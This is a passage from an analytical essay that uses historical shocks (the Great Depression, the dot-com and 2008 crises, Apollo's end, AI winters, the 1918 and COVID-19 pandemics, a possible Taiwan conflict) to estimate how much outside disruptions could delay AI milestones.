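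The 13% figure probably understates the crisis's effect on independent inventors, because the comparison counties suffered too. *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression* (Mitchener and Richardson) shows that surviving banks also cut their lending when depositors rushed to withdraw money. These cuts explain about a third of the fall in commercial bank lending from 1929 to 1932, more than twice as much as bank failures do. A county with no suspended banks could therefore still have had very little money to lend or invest. But the crisis can't explain the whole national fall of 41%, since independent inventors had been losing ground to companies before it began.

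Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas's *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (2014) studies companies with their own research laboratories, which were the most likely to matter for advanced technology. In counties where banks suffered more, these companies produced fewer and less important patents, especially in industries that needed a lot of capital. But the total damage was limited because many research companies were in counties with sounder banks or in industries that needed less capital. This fits Field's laboratory figures. The crisis hurt researchers who depended on outside money, but much of American industrial research did not depend on it.

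### Lost, moved and postponed

These findings involve three effects, each with its own consequence for a forecast: fewer projects start, some projects move to organisations that still have money, and people take longer to adopt existing inventions.

The national patent counts give a rough upper limit for the first effect. If technology advanced in proportion to the number of patents, the 1930s, at 80% of the 1920s rate, would have set it back by two years. The delay was shorter if the missing patents were mostly minor ones, as the citations suggest. This estimate ignores any growth in patenting that would have happened without the crisis, but applications were flat in the 1920s, which suggests there would have been little.

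A project that moves from an independent inventor to a company may lose little time, but only a limited amount of invention can have moved this way in the 1930s. Independent inventors produced 94,000 fewer patents that decade, and companies produced 16,000 more. Even if every extra company patent came from someone who would otherwise have worked alone, those patents replaced only about a sixth of the loss.

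Slow adoption can delay the benefits of a technology by years without delaying its invention. Investment was so low in the 1930s and 1940s that the average age of American buildings and equipment rose substantially. Field describes a "larder" of techniques that was stocked in the 1930s and used by industry later. In the 1930s, for example, planners worked out how to lay out suburbs for cars, and builders applied the designs on a large scale after 1945. Whether this delay belongs in an AI forecast depends on the milestone. It would not affect answers to the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were told to ignore adoption, but it could change a forecast of how many companies will use AI.

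### The dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis

Share prices of internet and technology companies collapsed from 2000, but patent applications in the United States dipped only slightly and temporarily below their 1990s trend. They grew by only 2.4% in each of 2002 and 2003, after averaging 6% a year in the 1990s. They never fell, and by 2007 they were about 2% above that trend.

Research spending shows more damage. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) examined American high-tech companies through the boom and the crash. Private research spending rose from 1.4% of US output in 1994 to about 1.9% in 2000, then fell to about 1.7%. Young companies' research budgets depended heavily on their profits and on selling new shares, while those of mature companies did not. As in the 1930s, organisations that relied on outside funding were more exposed.

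Progress in computing itself continued. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says competition shortened the product cycle for chips from three years to two in 1995. Intel, then the leading chipmaker, kept roughly to that pace through the crash, introducing new generations of manufacturing technology in 2001, early 2004 and early 2006. Three years after share prices peaked, *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) still described a "precipitous" fall in the price of information technology. Businesses also kept benefiting from equipment they had already bought. In September 2003, *Information technology and the U.S. productivity acceleration* (Fernald and Ramnath, 2003) reported that US productivity was still growing at a healthy pace.

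The 2008 crisis seems to have done more lasting harm. American patent applications rose from 456,154 in 2007 to 542,815 in 2012, according to National Law Review's *Millions of U.S. Patents, Follow-Up Re*. They grew 3.5% a year over that period, compared with 6.4% from 2000 to 2007. By 2012 they were 13% below the level they would have reached at the earlier rate, a delay of a little over two years. Nearly half of American patents went to foreign residents by then, so this reflects a worldwide slowdown as much as an American one. Two end points also can't show whether the crisis caused all of it.

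Comparing companies gives better evidence on the cause. *Financial Frictions and the Great Productivity Slowdown* (Romain Duval, Gee Hee Hong and Yannick Timmer, 2020) does this with data from many rich countries. Companies that entered the crisis with weaker finances had slower productivity growth afterwards than financially stronger ones, and the difference was larger in countries where credit tightened more. The weaker companies also cut back more on intangible investment, which includes research and software.

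New chips again arrived close to schedule. Intel introduced new generations in late 2007, early 2010 and spring 2012, so the gaps lengthened by only a few months. Growth did slow among the smaller machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. The performance of the 500th machine grew by about 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and by about 55% a year afterwards, while the combined performance of all 500 stayed on its old path until around 2013. One possible explanation is that ordinary buyers postponed purchases while the richest laboratories did not. Another is that individual processors had stopped getting much faster a few years before the crisis. If money was the main cause, the crisis delayed ordinary buyers' access to computing power more than it delayed the most powerful machines.

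### The end of Apollo

A government can also cut funding for one field while the rest of the economy carries on. NASA's share of US federal spending fell from about 4.4% in 1966, at the height of the Apollo programme to land people on the Moon, to about 1% by 1975. The government cancelled the last three planned landings and stopped making the Saturn V rocket that carried the crews.

In September 1969, two months after the first Moon landing, a group led by Vice President Spiro Agnew gave President Nixon options for future spaceflight, including a crewed landing on Mars in the 1980s. The dates in those options were forecasts conditional on funding. Nixon chose the cheaper space shuttle instead. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody landed there in the next fifty years.

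Work that had other customers or smaller budgets survived the cuts. NASA landed two robotic probes on Mars in 1976 and launched the Voyager probes to the outer planets in 1977. Chipmakers had relied on Apollo in the early 1960s, when its guidance computer used more than half of the integrated circuits made in the United States, but they had many other buyers by the time the programme ended. In Nordhaus's data, the cost of computing power fell almost as fast between 1965 and 1975 as in the decade before.

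Landing people on Mars had only one plausible funder, and when that funder lost interest, no richer organisation took over the project. The Depression's effect on innovation looks mild by comparison because inventors had many possible employers. When a technology has a single funder, a cut can delay it indefinitely instead of by a few years.

### AI's own funding collapses

AI research has had two periods of lost funding, often called "AI winters", the first in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill argued in a report for Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and the council then withdrew support from most British AI research. In the United States, Congress had told the military in 1969 to fund only research with a direct military purpose. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, became less willing to pay for open-ended AI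 work and did not renew a five-year programme on speech recognition when it ended in 1976.

By then one of the programme's systems, Harpy, could recognise connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Speech research continued at IBM, where Frederick Jelinek's group had been developing the statistical methods that later dominated the field. At Stanford, researchers built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred rules taken from medical specialists. Such programs, called expert systems, became the basis of a commercial boom in the 1980s.

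The second collapse followed that boom. Companies had bought expensive computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. By 1987 ordinary workstations could do the same work for less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Many expert systems proved costly to maintain. DARPA also cut back the AI part of its Strategic Computing programme, which had begun in 1983.

Again, some of the most important work continued or moved elsewhere. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had published their influential paper on training neural networks by backpropagation. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, used the method to read handwritten postcodes. The same year, IBM hired members of the Carnegie Mellon University team behind the chess computer Deep Thought. Their next machine, Deep Blue, beat the world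 champion in 1997.

Chess is one of the few areas of AI with a consistent measure of performance through both AI winters. On the scale used for human players, the best programs were rated about 1,500 in the late 1960s, 2,250 in 1983 and 2,550 by the end of the 1980s. They gained roughly 50 points a year, with no obvious slowdown in either winter. But chess programs improved largely because computers got faster, and a few people could build one. Their steady progress is therefore weak evidence about language or vision research, which had no comparable scores.

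Growth in the computing power used to train AI systems didn't visibly slow down either. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimates that this computing power doubled about every 20 months from the 1950s to 2010. But the paper covers so few systems from the early decades that a pause of several years could easily go unnoticed.

Nordhaus's figures on the cost of computing are more complete, and they don't track AI's booms and funding collapses. Costs took about 3.2 years to halve between 1975 and 1985, a decade that included the boom in expert systems, but only about 11 months between 1985 and 1995, when AI funding collapsed for the second time. AI researchers bought too few chips to affect the trend, so after each collapse they could return to much cheaper computers that other customers had paid to develop.

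## What pandemics did to research and invention

Unlike a financial crisis, a pandemic mostly deprives researchers of time, laboratories and contact with one another, although governments may spend heavily on the few fields that could end it. The influenza pandemic of 1918 had no clear effect on American invention. During COVID-19, scientists at first published more papers than usual, but from 2022 those in most rich countries published fewer.

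### Closures in 1918

The deadliest wave of influenza reached American cities in September 1918, and the pandemic had ended by the following April. Cities closed schools, banned public gatherings and isolated the sick, but some kept these measures much longer than others. *Lockdowns and Innovation* (Berkes, Deschênes and colleagues, 2020) used these differences to test whether keeping people apart harms invention.

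Researchers counted the patents that inventors in 50 large cities applied for each month from 1910 to 1926. For each city, they also added together the days that each type of measure against the 1918 flu was in force, which gave totals from 28 to 170. In the 18 cities with totals of 90 or more, patenting from September 1918 onwards was 7.4% higher than expected from the other 32 cities (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 13.1%). The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and most of the gap opened after the pandemic was over.

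Patents with several inventors showed a gain of about 20%, compared with 6% for those with one. If the closures had harmed invention by keeping inventors from talking to each other, teams should have suffered most. The most common measure, closing schools, probably did little to stop inventors from meeting. Berkes and colleagues think that longer measures may have spared businesses some disruption and uncertainty, but they can't test this directly.

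All 50 cities had influenza, so the comparison can't show how the disease itself affected invention. The only evidence on that is the overall trend. Patenting in these cities fell from early 1917, probably because the United States had entered the First World War, and rebounded sharply from October or November 1918, when influenza deaths were near their peak. The war ended that November, so the postwar recovery could have hidden a modest loss from influenza.

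### Fewer new projects in 2020

In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Myers, Tham and colleagues surveyed 4,535 senior scientists in the United States and Europe for *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*. Their research time had fallen by 24% on average. Chemists and biochemists, who need laboratories, lost 30–40%, while computer scientists, mathematicians and economists were among those who lost the least. Only 1.6% of the scientists contacted replied, and those with the most dramatic experiences may have been the most likely to reply.

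By January 2021 most of the lost working time had come back. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, repeated the survey and added questions about output. About a third of respondents had done some research on COVID-19, and they reported almost no change in output. The others reported losses at every stage of their work:

| Output of scientists not working on COVID-19 | Change from 2019 to 2020 |
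|---|---|
| Papers published | −9% |
| Papers submitted to journals | −15% |
| New projects started | −36% |

The losses are largest at the start of the research process because a published paper reports work that began long before. Suppose every project takes two years and a university normally starts 100 a year. If it starts only 64 in 2020, it still publishes 100 papers in both 2020 and 2021, and the drop appears in 2022. The count may rise at first, because scientists who can't get into their laboratories write up old data. Anyone who looked only at publication counts in early 2021 would have concluded that the pandemic had not harmed science.

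If progress depends on the number of projects started, a 36% fall lasting one year sets these scientists back about four months. This estimate is rough because the sample was self-selected and, as Gao and colleagues warn, scientists may have had different ideas of what counts as a new project.

### The papers that went missing later

*Discovery* (2026), a report by NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering, counts articles up to 2024, which is late enough to show whether the gap appeared. The table compares its counts with what they would have been if growth had continued at its 2014–2019 rate, which was 4.3% a year for the world and 0.7% for the United States.

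| Year | World articles, relative to trend | US articles, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +2% | +2% |
| 2021 | +6% | +5% |
| 2022 | +5% | −1% |
| 2023 | +2% | −5% |
| 2024 | +5% | −4% |

American scientists published about 32,000 papers above trend in 2020 and 2021, then about 45,000 below it from 2022 to 2024. Most of the missing papers may therefore have come out early. The net loss is about 13,000 papers, or ten days of normal output, though it was still growing in 2024.

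That is much less than the survey suggests, partly because the counts include research on COVID-19. This research made up 4.7% of all publications at its peak in September 2021, according to *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature*. Some of the scientists who dropped a project in 2020 may also have started it a year later.

Many other countries followed the American pattern. Rousseau, Garcia-Zorita and Sanz-Casado (2025), in *The long shadow of COVID-19*, found that research output peaked in 2021 and then fell for two years in most Western countries, Japan and Brazil, even when they left out the life sciences. They suggest that researchers used up their stock of existing ideas during the lockdowns, but say they can't fully explain the decline. Output in China and India kept growing, which is why the world total in the table stays above its trend.

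The world total looks weaker without the COVID-19 papers. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* (Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of journal articles on other subjects grew by 7% in 2020, 5% in 2021 and only 0.3% in 2022. The trend also depends on the database. World output rose every year in Scopus, which NCSES uses, but fell from 3.06 million papers in 2021 to 2.77 million in 2023 in Web of Science, the source for Pesquisa FAPESP's *Drop in number of scientific articles published worldwide*.

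Ecology and evolution offer a cleaner test because their researchers wrote few papers about COVID-19. *Immediate and longer-term impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific productivity* (Meirmans, Postma and colleagues, 2025) uses normally confidential submission records from 25 journals. Submissions had been growing by about 2% a year. They jumped by 11% at the start of the pandemic, then fell by about 11% a year until the data end in mid-2023, when they were roughly 27% below the old trend. After subtracting the early surplus, the net loss was between three and four months' submissions.

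This is close to the four months implied by the survey, but the match is partly coincidence. One bad year for new projects can't explain why submissions were still falling three years later. Growth had also begun to slow before 2020, so extending the old trend in a straight line exaggerates the loss. Some authors may also have switched to other journals.

### Patents and vaccines

Changes in patent applications also varied by field. Heinrich and Yang (2023), in *Innovation in times of Covid-19*, compared American applications from April 2020 to March 2021 with those from the year before. Applications fell by 7–8% in a typical field of technology, but rose by about 6% in the 50 fields where applications mentioned COVID-19 most often. Heinrich and Yang assume that the pandemic caused essentially all of the change. Many of these applications must have come from research that began before the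 pandemic.

Vaccines are the clearest case of acceleration. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the British regulator authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 2 December that year. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, took about four years in the 1960s.

Researchers had done much of the work behind the COVID-19 vaccines before the pandemic. They had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and knew which protein a vaccine should target. They had also spent decades learning to make medicines from messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. In their review of earlier research, Heinrich and Yang point to heavy public funding for both the vaccines and the basic science behind them.

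Governments also backed several vaccines at once and ordered doses before anyone knew which would work, so companies could start manufacturing during the trials. Some of these vaccines failed. Merck abandoned both of its vaccines in January 2021, and CureVac's mRNA vaccine was only 48% effective. High infection rates shortened the trials, because enough volunteers soon caught the disease for researchers to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups.

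In 2019, a forecaster could have estimated when regulators would first approve an mRNA vaccine for any disease, because companies were already testing some. The date of a COVID-19 vaccine could not have been forecast, because the disease was unknown. The pandemic almost certainly brought the first mRNA approval forward, a negative delay, though nobody can say by how many years.

The boost didn't extend to the research behind these technologies. Heinrich and Yang found no significant increase in patent applications in the fields whose patents COVID-related fields usually cite. The emergency seems to have sped up the use of existing knowledge more than the creation of new knowledge. Governments with the same budget in 1980 could not have bought an mRNA vaccine within a year, because the research it depends on had not been done.

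### AI in 2020 and 2021

The largest AI systems kept growing through the pandemic. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, published in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, or eight times as many, which amounts to a doubling every seven or eight months. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that training compute for the largest systems doubled about every ten months between 2015 and 2022. Two systems can't establish a trend, but these show no sign of a slowdown, even though chips were in short supply worldwide for much of the time between the two releases.

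The pandemic's effect on AI research as a whole is less clear. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from about 6,700 in 2019 to about 9,500 in 2020, then fell to about 9,100 in 2021 before rising to about 10,400 in 2022. The other sciences also had a surge followed by a dip. But NeurIPS submissions had grown by around 40% in both 2019 and 2020, and growth that fast might have paused even without the pandemic.

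The evidence on computer science as a whole is mixed. Myers and colleagues found that computer scientists lost relatively little research time, but Gao and colleagues found that new projects fell by similar amounts in almost every field. Heinrich and Yang list computing among the fields where patenting suffered. An analysis reported in Lab Manager, a trade magazine, found that computer science had one of the most notable falls in publications in 2020. Postponed conferences may explain part of that fall, because computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences.

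Many computer scientists therefore probably lost some work, while the richest companies kept building larger systems. COVID-19 probably caused almost no delay to milestones that depend on the most advanced systems, but it could have delayed those that depend on many small research groups by a few months.

### A deadlier pandemic

Neither the 1918 influenza nor COVID-19 killed a large share of working researchers. The 1918 influenza killed about 675,000 Americans, about 0.7% of the population. It was unusually dangerous for young adults, but nearly all scientists and engineers survived it. COVID-19 mostly killed people past working age. After both pandemics, universities and factories reopened with most of their staff.

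The record therefore contains little evidence about a pandemic that killed, for example, a tenth of all researchers. The Nazi dismissals of scientists are a better guide to that than anything from 1918 or 2020, and Waldinger found that science departments which lost people were still behind decades later. Even that comparison may be too optimistic, because many of the dismissed scientists carried on working abroad, and German departments could hire from a population that had not lost a tenth of its trained scientists. A very deadly pandemic could also leave too few people to run power stations and chip factories, which kept operating through most of COVID-19. A forecaster should estimate the effects of such a pandemic separately, with a much wider range of possible delays, instead of multiplying the effects of COVID-19 by the number of deaths.

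## How far the historical record applies to AI

AI companies need chips, money, researchers and better algorithms. A disruption can cut off one of these without affecting the others. The most useful precedent is therefore a case in which the same input ran short, even if a very different event caused the shortage.

| Input | What could cut it off | Closest past cases | What is different now |
|---|---|---|---|
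| Chips and data centres | War or blockade around Taiwan | Thai floods of 2011, chip shortage of 2020–2022 | One island makes nearly all the leading AI chips |
| Money | A crash in AI investment | Great Depression, dot-com crash, AI winters | Chipmakers now depend on AI companies too |
| Researchers | A deadly pandemic, dismissals, closed borders | Nazi dismissals, COVID-19 | AI does part of the research |
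| Algorithms | Loss of contact between scientists | First World War and the boycott after it | Leading companies already keep many methods secret |

Researchers and algorithms are probably the least exposed to such shocks. AI researchers can work from home, as they did in 2020, and companies that already hide their methods from one another have less to lose from a break in scientific contact than the chemists of 1914 did. But research is becoming more dependent on chips. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) notes that the leading companies keep their best models to themselves and use them to build new ones. A company that runs short of chips would therefore lose some of its research labour, which was not true of any laboratory in the earlier cases.

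### Two small precedents for a chip shortage

In October 2011, floods swamped factories north of Bangkok. Thailand made around two-fifths of the world's hard disks at the time. Western Digital, one of the largest manufacturers, shipped about 58 million drives in the quarter before the floods and about half as many in the next. Prices of common models roughly doubled within weeks. Production recovered within a year, but many prices took longer to fall back.

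Storage prices had been falling steeply before the floods, so when they returned to their pre-flood level after 18 months, they were 18 months behind the earlier trend. Prices also fell more slowly after 2011 than before, but the floods were not the only cause. Engineers were finding it harder to fit more data on a disk, and manufacturers had already agreed to mergers that left only three major companies.

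A 20% shortfall in chips during the 2020–2022 shortage hurt 169 industries and took 0.5 to 1 percentage points off economic growth, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited in ChinaTalk's 2022 discussion *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* Yet the largest AI systems kept growing, partly because the worst shortages were of chips other than those used for AI. The Stimson Center describes a breakdown in the supply of everyday "mature" chips, which shut down car and appliance assembly lines.

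AI companies can usually outbid other customers for scarce goods, but that would not help them if the factories that make their chips stopped. They also have little spare chip supply. In May, the American security think tank CNAS (2026) expected that chip production would probably limit the growth of AI computing for at least another year.

### What a conflict over Taiwan would cut off

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) traces how companies make an AI processor. Nvidia designs it and TSMC typically manufactures it. SK hynix, Samsung or Micron supply the memory. TSMC joins the parts using its CoWoS packaging process, and contractors such as Hon Hai assemble the finished systems.

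Estimates of Taiwan's share of chip production depend on which chips they count. RAND puts TSMC's share of logic chips at ten nanometres or smaller at 92%, while MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) gives Taiwan over 60% of chips below ten nanometres and over 90% of those below three. Smaller numbers mean more advanced technology. The higher figures are the better guide for AI, because TSMC's Taiwanese plants do nearly all of the most advanced manufacturing and packaging, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026).

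Other factories could not simply take over. Chips from one manufacturer are not direct substitutes for another's, as CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* points out, so Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to a different production process. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) adds that rival factories would have no free capacity and would need time to reach a decent yield (the share of chips that work). TSMC has plants in Arizona, but chips made there often still need advanced packaging in Taiwan, according to a post on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum.

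### Twenty months or fifteen years

The two estimates quoted in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* rest on different assumptions. One of them, 20 months, comes from a report on how long other companies would need to catch up with TSMC, but the essay doesn't explain what catching up means. If it means matching TSMC's technology, the rivals would still have to build the missing factories afterwards. The figure covers the whole interruption only if they could expand production at the same time.

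The other estimate, that production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years, comes from ChinaTalk's introduction to its discussion, which gives no calculation. It assumes that war or an embargo destroys Taiwan's whole chip industry, including its suppliers of specialised materials, and that other countries have to relearn the engineering. One guest, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, is somewhat less pessimistic. Breckenfeld thinks "a few years" is an optimistic estimate for building new factories, and that without Taiwan's engineers the rest of the world would be at least a decade behind.

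ChinaTalk's estimate of a fall to early-2000s levels looks too large. According to TIME, Taiwan makes nearly a third of the computing power the world adds each year. If the amount added each year normally doubles every two years, losing a third of it would set the world back about 14 months. A fall to early-2000s levels would require most factories elsewhere to stop too, perhaps for lack of Taiwanese materials. The estimate might instead refer to the number of chips, which has grown much more slowly than their computing power, but then we can learn little about AI from it. It also predates most of TSMC's expansion in Arizona.

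To turn these estimates into delays, we need to allow for the chips that companies already own. If a war in Taiwan cut off the supply of new chips, a data centre in Texas could keep running on the ones it has. The cut would mainly stop the stock of chips from growing, whereas the bombing of a university destroyed what was already there.

Suppose the computing power of all installed AI chips doubles every year. Just before the war, factories are adding to this stock at a rate of about 69% per year. The war cuts production to a tenth of that rate, so the stock grows each year by only about 7% of its prewar size. After the interruption, the stock goes back to doubling every year. The middle column is an invented case in which replacing Taiwan's factories takes five years.

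| | 20 months | 5 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the stock during the interruption | 12% | 35% | 104% |
| Time that growth would have taken without a war | 2 months | 5 months | 1 year |
| Delay in the stock | 1.5 years | 4.6 years | 14 years |
| Delay in a later milestone, if chips drive half of progress | 0.8 years | 2.3 years | 7 years |

The last row assumes that improvements in algorithms provide the other half of progress and continue at their normal rate. That assumption is generous, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But a company could move chips from serving customers to training new systems, which would reduce the slowdown in the first year or two. A milestone that was already close would also be delayed less than the table suggests. In the 15-year case, a milestone four years away would arrive a little under three and a half years late.

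The calculation leaves out chips wearing out. If more than about 7% of all the chips failed each year, the stock would shrink. Careful operators might keep failures below that rate for 20 months, but are unlikely to do so for 15 years.

The engineering arguments seem to fit the five-year case best of the three, though production outside Taiwan would probably grow during that time instead of staying at a tenth. If Taiwan's factories were lost for good, a reasonable central guess is therefore that an AI milestone would be delayed by one to three years. A blockade that ended after a few months with the factories intact would be more like the Thai floods.

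A war would also damage the economy that pays for AI. MUFG's chart puts the cost of a war at $10 trillion, or 10% of GDP, and a blockade at half that. Fortune (2023) quotes a lower estimate for a blockade, $2 trillion, from the research firm Rhodium Group. World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* describes a confidential 2022 industry report estimating that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11% and China's by 16%. The delays in the table could therefore understate the effect of a war, because they assume that companies can still afford every chip that factories produce.

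It is less clear which country would fall further behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would harm Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because the West gets its advanced chips there. The essay on war timelines replies that China also relies on Taiwanese chips and would lose access to American ones, so the United States might keep much of its lead. This question matters more for forecasts of when a particular country will reach a milestone than for forecasts of when any company in the world will.

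### A crash in AI investment

Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) expect AI share prices to fall whether or not today's prices are rational. They give this as their own view in *The AI boom*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog. If investors are overconfident, prices will fall when their confidence fades. But prices can also fall because the technology succeeds. While few firms use a new technology, investors can spread the risk by owning other shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they demand a higher return for holding shares. This lowers prices unless profits grow fast enough to compensate.

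So a crash in AI shares is not in itself evidence that AI is failing. It delays milestones only if companies then buy fewer chips or hire fewer researchers. The post doesn't estimate that effect, because it is about the danger to the euro area, but it warns that governments and central banks have much less room to soften a crash than they had after the dot-com boom.

AI is unusually sensitive to changes in spending. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) estimates that the computing power used for training had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and attributes most of this to rising budgets. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, budgets must have nearly tripled annually to produce that growth. Even if budgets only stayed flat for two years, computing power would grow at about a quarter of its usual pace on a logarithmic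 scale. By the formula for a temporary slowdown, the delay would be about a year and a half.

Part of that delay would happen even without a crash, because no budget can triple every year for long. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that total capital spending on AI might soon exceed $1 trillion a year. Measuring the damage from a crash against a continuation of the recent spending trend would therefore exaggerate it.

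The Depression and the dot-com crash suggest that a financial crisis would do most harm to companies that rely on outside money. Epoch AI expects the cash flows of Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, together with the bond market, to pay for most new data centres. Younger companies are more exposed, including specialist cloud providers with shaky finances and AI developers that sell shares to raise money. If these companies failed, many of their staff would probably move to richer firms, as many independent inventors did in the 1930s, and somebody would buy the chips in their data centres cheaply.

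The AI winters offer limited reassurance about a funding collapse today. Other customers kept paying for better chips while AI funding was low, and those chips later helped AI recover. AI chips are now among the chip industry's most profitable products. If AI companies stopped buying them, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to develop the next generation, so a long funding collapse could slow hardware progress.

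### Would war or rivalry speed AI up?

Conflict might bring a milestone forward in three main ways. Governments could pay for a crash programme, as they did for electronics in the 1940s. Countries that lose access to foreign chips could develop their own faster. Researchers short of chips could find more efficient methods, which *No More GPUs* predicts the AI community would try to do in a severe shortage.

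China offers the best current evidence on the second of these mechanisms. Vision of Humanity reports that American export limits pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster, though the companies still struggle with performance. Lee and Thompson report that opponents of the limits warn China could come to dominate chips as it has solar panels and electric cars, while supporters answer that the Chinese government has spent more than $200 billion on its chip industry since 2014 without success. Even if the opponents are right, a stronger Chinese industry would take years to bring any global milestone forward.

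A government crash programme would also add less to AI progress than such programmes added to technology in the 1940s. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. That is about 3% of the $1 trillion a year that companies may soon spend on AI. Early electronic computing had hardly any private funding, so government contracts could transform it. A modern government could do more by directing scarce chips to one project than by paying for research that companies already fund, but that would help the world's leading system and leave fewer chips for all the others.

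Rivals may also try to hold each other back. Lawfare suggests that if Chinese leaders believed the United States was close to a breakthrough, they could look for ways to slow it down. In around a third of the recent AI-race exercises described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), computing power was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and the players representing China seized TSMC's factories, which set Western AI companies back significantly. Because these were games, they show what informed players find plausible, not how often such a seizure would happen.

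The question *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* stood at 18% on a small play-money prediction market. This is weak evidence, but such a war does seem unlikely to shorten timelines. If it closed Taiwan's chip factories, it would more likely slow AI down, because extra money couldn't replace them quickly. Rivalry without fighting could well speed AI up, because it adds money and leaves the factories running.

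### 2026 as a partial test

Three shocks hit AI or its suppliers in 2026. The first was the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February, which mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz. According to Epoch AI, the closure disrupted a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and blocked the Gulf's helium exports, about a third of world supply. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas, and chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers. Iran also attacked Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf.

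Epoch AI predicted in April that even a long closure would not be a huge problem for AI. TSMC's electricity bill in 2024 was less than 3% of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten production, but gas prices in Asia had risen by only about 70%. Epoch AI assumed there would be no dramatic escalation. Fighting flared up again in July, and the Bundesbank's *Financial markets* (2026) reports that investors then expected higher interest rates in the euro area.

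The second shock was the US government's June export-control order on two of Anthropic's models, which became available again on 1 July. The PHLX index of chip shares then lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026).

AI kept improving through all this. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

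This is good evidence that leading companies can work through disruptions of this size, but none of the three seriously interrupted their supply of chips or money. The June order only limited access to existing models, and for less than three weeks. The fall in chip shares came too late to affect a model released on 9 November, which ran on chips that companies had bought long before. The index also doesn't show how high the score would have been in a calmer year.

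Larger shocks can't be estimated by scaling up these small ones. Profits, stockpiles and spare suppliers absorb a shortage up to a point, and then production stops. ChinaTalk makes the same argument about the earlier chip shortage, when American companies held only five days' stock. A 20% shortfall slowed industry, but a complete one would have shut down whole industries.

### The disasters missing from the record

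Science recovered, at least worldwide, from both world wars, the Depression, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. This record is subject to a selection effect, so it doesn't show that science always recovers. If one of those events had ended organised science for good, nobody would now be compiling publication counts or writing AI forecasts. Anyone able to study the record must live in a world where science survived, however likely or unlikely that was.

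Survivorship bias hides only the most extreme outcomes. If the Second World War had permanently halved the growth of science, historians would still be here to notice. The absence of such a case is evidence that large shocks don't usually do that kind of damage. It offers much less reassurance about a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that destroyed most universities and chip factories at once.

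Five recoveries are also a small sample. If each shock had a 25% chance of causing a permanent worldwide slowdown, all five recoveries would still happen about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Even if the chance were 45%, they would happen about 5% of the time. These figures treat the five events as independent and equally severe, which they were not. The 1918 influenza and COVID-19 were much milder tests than the wars.

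A forecaster should therefore treat a catastrophe without recovery as a separate case instead of extrapolating from the delays that past wars caused. After such a catastrophe the milestone may never arrive, and forecasters can't use the historical record to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is.

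## How to estimate the chance that the condition fails

For disruptions short of such a catastrophe, the historical record does give a starting estimate of their likelihood. That estimate depends heavily on how bad an event has to be to count. The United States has had a recession about every six years since the Second World War, but only one Great Depression in more than a century.

### Choosing a threshold

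The threshold should match the condition in the forecast. If the forecaster left the condition vague, a sensible choice is to count any outside shock that would delay the milestone by at least a year.

No historical dataset uses a threshold like that. Researchers count deaths or falls in national output, because governments recorded those. A forecaster therefore usually has to start with a broad class of events and estimate what share of them would be severe enough. By a simple count, great powers have fought each other in seven wars since 1815, but only the two world wars clearly interrupted science worldwide. The base rate for wars that clearly do so is less than a third of the base rate for great-power wars.

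### From a yearly rate to a chance over a period

Dividing the number of events by the number of years gives a hazard rate, h. If the hazard rate stays constant, the chance of at least one event in t years is:

chance = 1 − e^(−h·t)

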